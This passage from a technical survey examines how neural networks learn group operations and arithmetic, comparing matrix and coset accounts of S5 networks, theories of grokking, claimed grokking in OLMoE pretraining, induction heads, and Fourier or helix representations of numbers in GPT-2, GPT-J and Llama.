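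In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply the matrices of *a* and *b*, the MLP multiplies them, and the output layer multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal. This sum is largest when the candidate is the right answer.

On S5, the network that the team studied most closely used two irreps. In the four-dimensional standard irrep, a candidate's score is the number of places where it matches the right arrangement, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the best wrong answers, which have two objects swapped, match in three places and score 2. In the sign irrep, candidates score 1 if they differ from the right answer by an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. If both irreps have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2, so adding sign increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

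These two patterns explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Each active neuron matched only one of the patterns, 119 the standard and 7 the sign, while 2 other neurons never became active. Removing the part of the MLP activity that corresponds to the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, far worse than guessing.

The team then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups with four seeds each, and ran 50 seeds of the MLP on S5. They found evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not for strong universality, in which networks develop the same features and circuits. Every network appeared to use the matrix algorithm, but the seed affected which irreps it learned, how many, and in what order. On S5 most networks learned two irreps, usually sign and standard, and none learned the six-dimensional one.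 Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than MLPs, although they had more weights.

The team's own results do not fully support even the claim about a common algorithm. Keeping only the predicted part of the scores should leave the loss nearly unchanged, but for transformers on addition modulo 118, it raised the average loss from 0.00000017 to 0.255. That is still well below the loss from guessing, about 4.8, but in at least one network the algorithm did not account for everything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still learn which irreps a network uses only after training it.

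### The dispute over cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and came to a different conclusion. They explain the networks using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, all the rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a subgroup of S5, and all those that move the first object to the third position form one of its cosets.

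A typical neuron in these networks detects whether the combined rearrangement moves a particular object to a particular target place. This happens when the first rearrangement moves the object to the same intermediate place from which the second moves an object to the target. The neuron assigns the five possible intermediate places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input, and the same values with the opposite sign for the other, so the two values cancel exactly when the places match.

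But a neuron outputs zero for negative totals as well as for a total of zero, so its output is the same for a match as for half of the mismatches. A second neuron with all signs reversed gives a nonzero output for those mismatches. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, identify every rearrangement in S5. Other neurons record whether a rearrangement consists of an even or odd number of swaps.

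Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups for the one whose cosets best accounted for its activity. More than 99.2 percent of neurons met the researchers' criterion for fitting some subgroup, most of them almost exactly. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

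They also tested predictions by changing the finished networks:

| Change | Prediction from the coset account | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | The values no longer cancel | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | The values still cancel | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the two embeddings | The inputs carry different cosets, so the checks fail | 1% | 4.8 |
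| Make each neuron output the absolute value of its total | Each neuron now detects every mismatch | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last row is the most informative. Replacing a trained network's activation function would normally damage the network, but the coset account, unlike the matrix account, gives a reason to expect an improvement.

The two teams disagree about what the neurons calculate, although their accounts predict much the same scores. The number of places in which two rearrangements agree equals the number of certain cosets that contain both. The diagonal sum of the standard matrices is this number minus 1, so a network can produce the matrix algorithm's scores by counting cosets, without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for the matrix product inside their networks and found it only for the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers.

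Chughtai and colleagues had used a close fit to the scores, probing of the neurons and ablation, much as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition. These checks can show that a structure matters, but ablation does not distinguish between two explanations that both depend on the part removed. To choose between them, a researcher has to find a change for which they predict different results, such as the one in the absolute-value test. One team missed the rival explanation even though the researchers knew the task completely and could examine every input. Neither is possible for a language model, so a good fit and a successful ablation are weaker evidence there.

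### Attempts to unify the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two explanations. Every matrix of S5's standard irrep permutes the same five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. A neuron's weights are built from a pair of these points. Irreps therefore describe the space in which the network works, and the permuted points explain why its neurons take only a few distinct values.

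Their test is stricter than measuring explained variance. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a particular network, allowing for every way the network deviates from the idealized version. Checking all 14,400 inputs always gives the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the proof shorter. For S5, the program ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee with less computation than the full check. For the other 55 percent of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the error limits too loose.

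In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose a common algorithm for modular addition. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and the cosets have only one number in common.

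Waves can do this approximately. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 has a period of exactly 6, so a neuron that follows it gives 2, 8 and 14 the same value. With a modulus of 67, the period is about 6.09, so the values are only similar. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with similar values an approximate coset. Combining several frequencies singles out the right answer.

They also calculated how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score with 90 percent probability. Six are enough for a modulus of 113, and thirteen for a modulus of a million. This logarithmic growth matched the number of frequencies they counted in trained MLPs, Clock-type transformers and Pizza-type transformers.

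The team replaced neuron activity with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, and accuracy mostly stayed at 100 percent. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. This is good evidence that wave-shaped neuron activity is common to these designs. However, the shared algorithm is general enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how each combines its inputs. Its extension to all groups is a conjecture, since the team tested only modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for rearrangements.

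Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the distinction that Zhong and colleagues drew. They group all the neurons that belong to one frequency and study the shape of their joint activity. Across hundreds of circuits, they find equivalent shapes with constant and with trainable attention, and conclude that both designs use the same algorithm. However, the right answer's score depends much more on *a* − *b* in one design than in the other, and anyone who holds that the algorithm is the same still has to explain why.

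### Why training produces waves

Theorists have tried to derive these solutions for networks simple enough to analyze. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies a network with two layers of weights, no biases, and neurons that square their input. When trained with plain gradient descent and no regularization, the network generalized late on many modular operations, given enough data and time.

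The solution that Gromov constructed gives each neuron a single frequency. A neuron's weights for the inputs *a* and *b* follow cos(*wa* − *φ*) and cos(*wb* − *ψ*), where *φ* and *ψ* are phases that shift the waves. Its output weight for the answer *c* follows cos(*wc* − *φ* − *ψ*). Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces twice their product, which equals

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) − *φ* − *ψ*) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) − *φ* + *ψ*).

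Multiplying the first term by the output weight gives half of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), plus a term that depends on the phases. With many neurons at evenly spread phases, everything that depends on the phases cancels, leaving the Clock's score. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) compares a similar construction with networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11, and finds that training produces the same kind of periodic weights.

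This shows that a solution made of waves exists, but many other sets of weights could fit the table. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Morwani and colleagues, addresses why training would produce this one. The margin is the difference between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score on the hardest example, with the size of the weights held fixed. McCracken and colleagues report that Morwani's team proved Gromov's solution has the largest possible margin, with every frequency in use.

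Using more frequencies gives the right answer a larger margin. For modulus 113, the five equal waves described earlier give a margin of 2.41. Spreading the same total strength evenly over all 56 frequencies raises the margin to 5.04, because every wrong answer then has the same slightly negative score.

Nanda and colleagues' transformers nevertheless used only a few of the 56 waves. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer do use them all if each number has its own fixed input. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the count to a handful, and the team does not know why. The margin argument therefore explains why networks use waves better than it explains how many they use.

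Neither argument explains the delay. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), by Mohamadi and colleagues, attributes it to the kernel regime, an early stage in which the weights barely move from their starting values. During this stage, the network behaves like a method that compares examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The numbers start as arbitrary symbols, so two sums count as similar only if they share a number.

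In an addition table, that similarity is misleading. Each answer appears once in every row and column, so no other cell in the row or column of 3 + 5 can contain its answer, which is 1 in the modulus 7 table shown earlier. For two-layer networks, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network in the kernel regime needs a constant fraction of the whole table to generalize. Networks outside that regime can generalize from far less, and the team's experiments indicate that regularized training eventually finds them. On this account, the delay is the time a network takes to leave the kernel regime.

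Newer theories cover more operations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes how irreps emerge for any finite group, but it assumes the network trains on the complete table, so there are no hidden cells to generalize to. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) predicts that networks learn smaller irreps before larger ones. The effect grows with sequence length and is slight when a network combines only two elements, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues did not find a strict order.

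Language models break the assumptions of these theories in different ways:

| Assumption | Theory that uses it | Situation in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of weights and neurons that square their input | Gromov, Morwani and colleagues | Many layers, with attention and other activation functions |
| The network can give the right answer the highest score on every training example | Morwani and colleagues | The same words can precede different next words |
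| The symbols start out interchangeable | Mohamadi and colleagues | Words differ in frequency and have other uses |
| Training covers the complete table | The 2026 theory for all finite groups | Text contains only some combinations, unevenly often |

More realistic toy tasks could relax the first and last assumptions step by step. The second assumption is harder to relax. When identical text continues in two ways, no network can rank both continuations first, so no network can have a positive margin on all the data. The margin theorem therefore does not imply that a language model will represent the weekdays as a circle. Such a circle may instead come from the statistics of text.

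## Looking for the same training behaviour in large language models

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, mostly in a single pass. On an addition table, the curves for training accuracy and test accuracy reveal grokking. Pretraining lacks these two curves, and developers judge the model by benchmarks that look different from the training text. To look for grokking in pretraining, researchers have to decide what counts as memorizing, what counts as generalizing, and which test questions correspond to which training text.

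These decisions can loosen the definition of grokking. *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) defines it as test performance that keeps improving long after the training loss has converged. That would include any model whose benchmark scores keep rising late in training, even if they had been rising from the start. In a later version of the paper, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) look for a surge in benchmark performance that begins long after the loss on related training text has leveled off, which is closer to the toy result.

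### Delays in the pretraining of OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Its layers contain many subnetworks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. They drew 10,000 samples of pretraining text in each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They also report 10,000 test samples per domain, though their code benchmark, HumanEval+, has only 164 problems.

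A training sample counts as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value from then on. The team set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25 percent of the samples qualified before the end of training.

To measure generalization, the researchers first had to fine-tune the checkpoints to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then ran the benchmarks without the tenth of the questions that had most likely appeared in the pretraining data. They counted a question as learned from the checkpoint after which the answers stayed right, with at most one error.

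Finally, the team grouped the training samples by the step at which the model memorized them and the questions by the step at which it learned them, and matched the groups by the similarity of their texts. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), shows four pairs from mathematics:

| Training text memorized at step | Matched questions learned at step | Delay in steps |
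|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The team concludes that grokking occurs in pretraining, but locally and at different times for different data, with longer delays for harder text. They say global grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its data together and later improves on most test questions together, cannot be found in pretraining.

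### How such a delay could arise without grokking

"Memorized" is a much weaker standard here than in a toy task, where a network that has memorized its training cells is almost certain of every answer. Li and colleagues checked how sensitive their results are to the loss threshold by trying values between 1.5 and 2.0 per token. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14 percent, and at 1.5, about 22 percent.

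A model can also memorize a sample in this sense before reading it. Step 5,000 is less than half a percent of the way through the run, so if the text came in random order, OLMoE had read almost none of the samples in the earliest group by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that loss can converge before the model reaches a text, and that earlier researchers might have called this generalization. It is generalization by the definition used for toy tasks, so the delay in the table may be between an easier kind of generalization and a harder one.

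A benchmark score can also rise late if it counts only fully solved problems. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right with the same probability. At 70 percent per step it solves 3 percent of such problems, at 90 percent it solves 35 percent, and at 97 percent it solves 74 percent. Steady progress on single steps would look like a late surge in solved problems. Fine-tuning also makes the mathematics score harder to interpret, because the score reflects both pretraining and three passes through a separate set of mathematics problems.

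The selection of questions is a more serious problem, because it can produce a jump even in a model that learns nothing. If a model answered each question correctly half the time at every checkpoint, one question in sixteen would by chance be wrong at step 735,000 and right at all three later checkpoints. As a group, those questions would jump from zero to 100 percent accuracy at step 855,000. Li and colleagues mainly analyzed questions that the model ended up answering consistently right, and sorted them by when this began, so some of the sharpness in their curves comes from the sorting.

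They also concentrated on text that the model memorized early, because this leaves more checkpoints to study afterwards. It also leaves more room for a positive delay to arise by chance. If there was one group of questions per checkpoint, pairing the four earliest training groups with question groups at random would put every question group later than its training group about one time in four. The question groups also follow the same order as the training groups, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That is better evidence of a connection, though easy text and easy questions would line up this way without one causing the other.

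Three controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Apply the loss threshold to new text from the same sources. If unread text qualifies at the same checkpoints as training text, there is no gap between fitting and generalizing, and so no grokking in the original sense.
- Fine-tune each checkpoint twice with different seeds, sort the questions using one set of runs and plot accuracy from the other. A jump produced by luck would mostly disappear.
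- Shuffle the pairing between text and questions many times, and check whether the real delays differ from the shuffled ones.

### Similar curves, different causes

Even a delay that passed these tests would not show that a language model goes through the same internal change as a network trained on addition. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyze a much simpler model that also generalizes late. Each example has one useful input of size *ε*, which always indicates the right class, and hundreds of random inputs. The model quickly uses the random inputs to fit the training examples. Its reliance on the useful input, *θ*, grows at roughly

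d*θ*/d*t* = 2*εq* *θ*(1 − *θ*),

where *q* is the part of the training labels that the random inputs cannot fit. This has the same form as the equation for the two-weight network described earlier. Making the useful input ten times weaker makes the wait ten times longer, if *q* and the starting value stay the same. The delay occurs without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. In Varma and colleagues' theory, by contrast, weight decay drives the transition. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that late generalization also occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay, and that tuning can lengthen or remove the delay.

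Li and colleagues looked for an internal change in OLMoE. They described each text's route through the model as a list of the experts that received most of the routing weight in each layer. To compare two texts, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Early in training, almost all texts took the same route. The routes then diverged, and after the model had memorized a group of texts, their routes became more alike again. The team found no such trend when comparing mathematical texts with code, so the convergence seems to be specific to related texts. They also measured how smoothly each text's route continues from one layer to the next, using a measure called pathway consistency. They report that it increased during training, although the printed formula gives higher values to more erratic routes.

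Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance between routes and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. But the team used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with only four to six points. Over so few checkpoints, any two quantities that move steadily in one direction correlate almost perfectly, including accuracy and the step number. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model with 55 million weights, without fine-tuning, and again found strong correlations. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning created the pattern, but shared trends could still explain it.

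The accompanying theorem does not identify the mechanism either, because it assumes a one-layer model whose router never changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed five frequencies from their network, it stopped answering correctly. A comparable experiment on OLMoE would force texts back onto their earlier routes and measure whether accuracy falls.

### Two stricter definitions

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints and for defining grokking without a held-out set. They built a closer substitute for training and test cells. Their test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50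 percent.

The team trained small language models for 2,000 steps and searched the text from those steps for the phrase that decides each pair. They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase occurred word for word. In models with 60 million weights, exposed pairs usually reached 80 percent accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the others. For five of the six kinds of grammar that could be tested, the delay in at least two seeds was longer than in nearly all of 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. The sixth showed no delay, and the team left it out of the main analysis.

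The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but they don't show that exposure caused the delay. Phrases that occur in the text probably consist of more common words, which a model would learn earlier anyway. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase first appears after the model has learned the pair. The team could settle this by choosing phrases at random, removing them from the training text and training again.

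A second study, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), defines memorization more literally. A passage counts as memorized if the model can read its first 32 tokens and reproduce the next 32 exactly. The researchers followed such passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-weight model's top guess was right for more than 80 percent of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize, almost double the rate for comparison passages. Its BLiMP score reached a first plateau at about the same time. The researchers conclude that memorization happens during basic grammatical generalization, or even before it.

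The studies use different substitutes for the two curves:

| Study | Fitting the training data | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Right answers on training cells | Right answers on hidden cells |
| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on training text | Benchmark answers that stay right after fine-tuning |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80 percent on pairs whose phrase occurs in the text | 80 percent on the remaining pairs |
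| Eichin and colleagues | Continuing a passage word for word | Grammar score |

Pythia's early memorization is compatible with OLMoE's late benchmark gains, because grammar is easier than mathematics. But it makes a single sequence of memorizing first and generalizing later less plausible for language models. Using simulated updates at saved checkpoints, Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from other training text tend to undo the memorization of frequently repeated passages but mostly spare rare passages that were memorized. Weight decay removes the memorized answers in the toy network, while in Pythia the rest of the training text also helps remove memorized passages.

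### Induction heads

Researchers have had more success with a claim about training that involves a known mechanism, the induction head. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Lake Baikal and the word "Lake" appears again, the head raises the score of "Baikal". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the position after the earlier occurrence.

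*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed the training of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. It measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and the models' use of earlier text improved abruptly at the same time. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed no such jump. When the team changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, the jump appeared in one-layer models too.

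Removing the heads from small attention-only models also eliminated most of their in-context learning, which was strong causal evidence for the claim. The evidence was weaker for the largest models, where it was mainly that the two changes coincided.

Later work found that induction heads explain less of in-context learning in large models than results from small networks had suggested. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Across 12 models, learning from a few examples depended mostly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads therefore do occur in large models, but larger models may turn them into something more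 useful.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

In another case, researchers showed that a toy network could learn from examples by a particular method, and others doubted that language models use it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear regression. The network receives pairs of *x* and *y* and has to predict *y* for a new *x*. Starting from weights of zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error predicts

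*η* × the sum of *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*) over all examples,

where *η* is the step size. An attention layer without softmax can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new *x* with each *x*ᵢ and adds up the *y*ᵢ in proportion to the match. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for *x* = 3 is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, halfway from zero to the right answer of 6. Trained networks of this kind came close to the constructed solution.

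Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these networks were trained to do regression from examples, whereas language models pick up in-context learning from ordinary text. The constructed weights are also unlike those of real models. The sum above is the same whatever order the examples come in, but language models often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, prompting and actual gradient descent changed the model's outputs in different ways. They still call the idea an open hypothesis.

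*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) further weakens the positive evidence. Earlier researchers had measured how similar the effects of prompting and gradient descent are inside language models. Deutch and colleagues found comparable similarity in untrained models, which cannot learn from examples, so those similarity scores are not evidence that language models carry out gradient descent. The toy result still shows that attention can do so.

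### The order in which models learn skills

Toy networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, so language models might learn a combined skill after its parts. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and the composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

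The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, even though some had trained on quite different mixtures of text. Copying came first, in line with the early appearance of induction heads. Simple changes to letters and words followed, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally a long tail of harder problems.

Much of this agreement depends on the fixed threshold. The average correlation fell to 0.53 when the team instead recorded the point at which a model reached half of its own best accuracy on each task. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold also has a drawback. All tasks that a model never learns tie for last place, so it is enough for several models to fail the same hard tasks for the correlation to rise.

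Of 76 composites in the comparison, 54 appeared no earlier than either of their parts. This is expected if models learn composites by combining their parts, but much of it also follows from arithmetic. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72 percent of the time, so the composite passes an 80 percent threshold later. The exceptions are therefore informative. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. Those 3 all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while some composites use single words, so the supposed part may just have been harder to read.

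Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks. They represented each task by a function vector taken from the model and estimated its curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variance, depending on the model. However, some of the known tasks closely resembled the held-out ones. For instance, the method could use the curve for translating Spanish into English capitals to predict the curve for translating French into English capitals.

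When the predictions used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The predicted curves often had roughly the right shape but were at the wrong height. Simple skills therefore give some indication of when a language model will improve on a task that combines them, but a much poorer indication of how well it will do. Researchers could test whether the model actually combines the skills by comparing its accuracy on each composite task with the product of its accuracies on the component tasks at the same checkpoint. They could then disable one component skill and check whether the model also fails the composite task.

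## Comparing how language models add numbers

Ordinary addition is a natural first test of whether findings about modular addition transfer to language models, because the last digit of a sum is the sum of the two numbers' last digits modulo 10. For example, 6 + 8, 26 + 38 and 76 + 58 all end in 4.

The models in these studies also receive numbers in much the same form as toy networks do. Each number up to at least a few hundred is a single token, so the network receives "14" as one symbol, not as two digits. But unlike in modular addition, the sums do not wrap around, so computing only the last digit is not enough to distinguish 64 from 134. Language models also learn from text in which most numbers are prices, dates or quantities, and few are part of a sum.

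### A code for the number 14

Suppose a network represents numbers by Fourier features with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. At period *T*, the number 14 sits at 14/*T* of a turn, ignoring whole turns:

| Period | Angle of 14 | Other numbers at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | All other even numbers |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29 and so on |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34, 44 and so on |
| 100 | 50.4° | 114, 214 and so on |

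The numbers that share the first three angles with 14 are exactly those that end in 4. The long period separates most of them. For example, 4 is at 14.4 degrees and 24 is at 86.4. But 114 matches 14 at all four periods, and two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198. The network therefore also needs a signal for size that doesn't repeat, such as a direction along which position increases steadily with the number.

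A model can add the angles on each circle separately. At period 10, the angles of 6 and 8 are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, or 144 after subtracting a full turn. At period 100, the angles are 21.6 and 28.8 degrees, which add up to 50.4.

Period 100 alone would distinguish all numbers below 100, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the network also needs the short periods for precision, just as networks needed several frequencies for addition modulo 113. If the network scores answers by adding four equally strong waves, as in the Clock algorithm, the right answer gets 4 points, its neighbors get 1.12, and answers that are off by 10 get 3.81. A network that relies on this code should therefore usually get the last digit right, and its most common mistake should be being off by 10.

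### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of new questions correctly. To follow the calculation, the team applied the model's final scoring step to the output of earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder after division, such as all even numbers when the answer was 108.

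A Fourier transform of the scores had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, all of which depend only on the last digit. The team then removed either these fast waves (periods up to about 10) or the slower ones from the outputs of different layers:

| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
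| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the idea that the model uses slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast waves to determine its last digit. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers made answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing fast waves from the attention layers made answers wrong by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly handle size and the attention layers mainly handle the last digit. The evidence for attention's role is less clear, because removing fast waves from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when attention kept its fast waves, but by a further 51 points when attention had already lost them.

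GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights reached 94.4 percent accuracy and showed no such peaks. Its wrong answers were often off by one. So pretraining on text, rather than training on addition, had produced the fast waves. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54 percent when trained from scratch, but 100 percent in all five seeds when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings. The pretrained embeddings therefore help, but they contain more than waves. Removing only their periodic part before training would show how much of the benefit comes from the waves.

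The team also looked at errors in models without extra training on addition. In GPT-J, 93 percent of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of them were. A person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of mistake. The errors are weak evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal states were not available, use Fourier features.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without training them further. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was correct 80.5 percent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 percent.

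They propose that these models represent a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. A fitted matrix turns nine values into the model's internal vector: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. (The sine at period 2 is always zero for whole numbers, so eight values do the work.)

To test the helix, they used activation patching on GPT-J, with pairs of sums that differ in the first number. Into the second run they put either that number's original vector from the first run or an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the score of the first run's answer, at whichever layer the effect was largest:

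| Replacement for the first number's vector | Rise in score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 | 74% |
| Ninth-degree polynomial in *a* | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better on addition than the nine directions along which the number vectors vary most, even though those directions are chosen to fit the vectors. It therefore captures more of what matters for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data. Removing the helix from the model's state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But the helix did worse than the nine directions on multiplying by 1.5, dividing and solving a simple equation, so number vectors probably contain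 other structure that those tasks use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine-value helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than a general summary with 27 directions. The researchers also fitted waves to the inputs of the most important 1 percent of neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

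The researchers call this procedure the Clock algorithm, but they could not find the step in which the model multiplies cosines and sines. The helix for the sum is evidence of how the model stores the answer, but a network that added by the Pizza algorithm, or by looking up stored cases, could store its answer in the same form. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama may use additional methods.

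They also suggest why a model would use circles when a line seems simpler. A line fits GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. The unexplained 0.3 percent of the variation corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, but picking the right whole number needs an error below one half. Adding positions along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

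GPT-J's mistakes match the four-wave calculation above. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. Failure to carry does not seem to be the cause, because answers 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last stage, where the scores repeat with period 10 and are biased towards smaller numbers.

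### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. They argue that each model uses a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each slightly raise the scores of certain answers, rather than a general algorithm or memorized sums.

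One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but more of them raise the score of 158 than that of any competing number.

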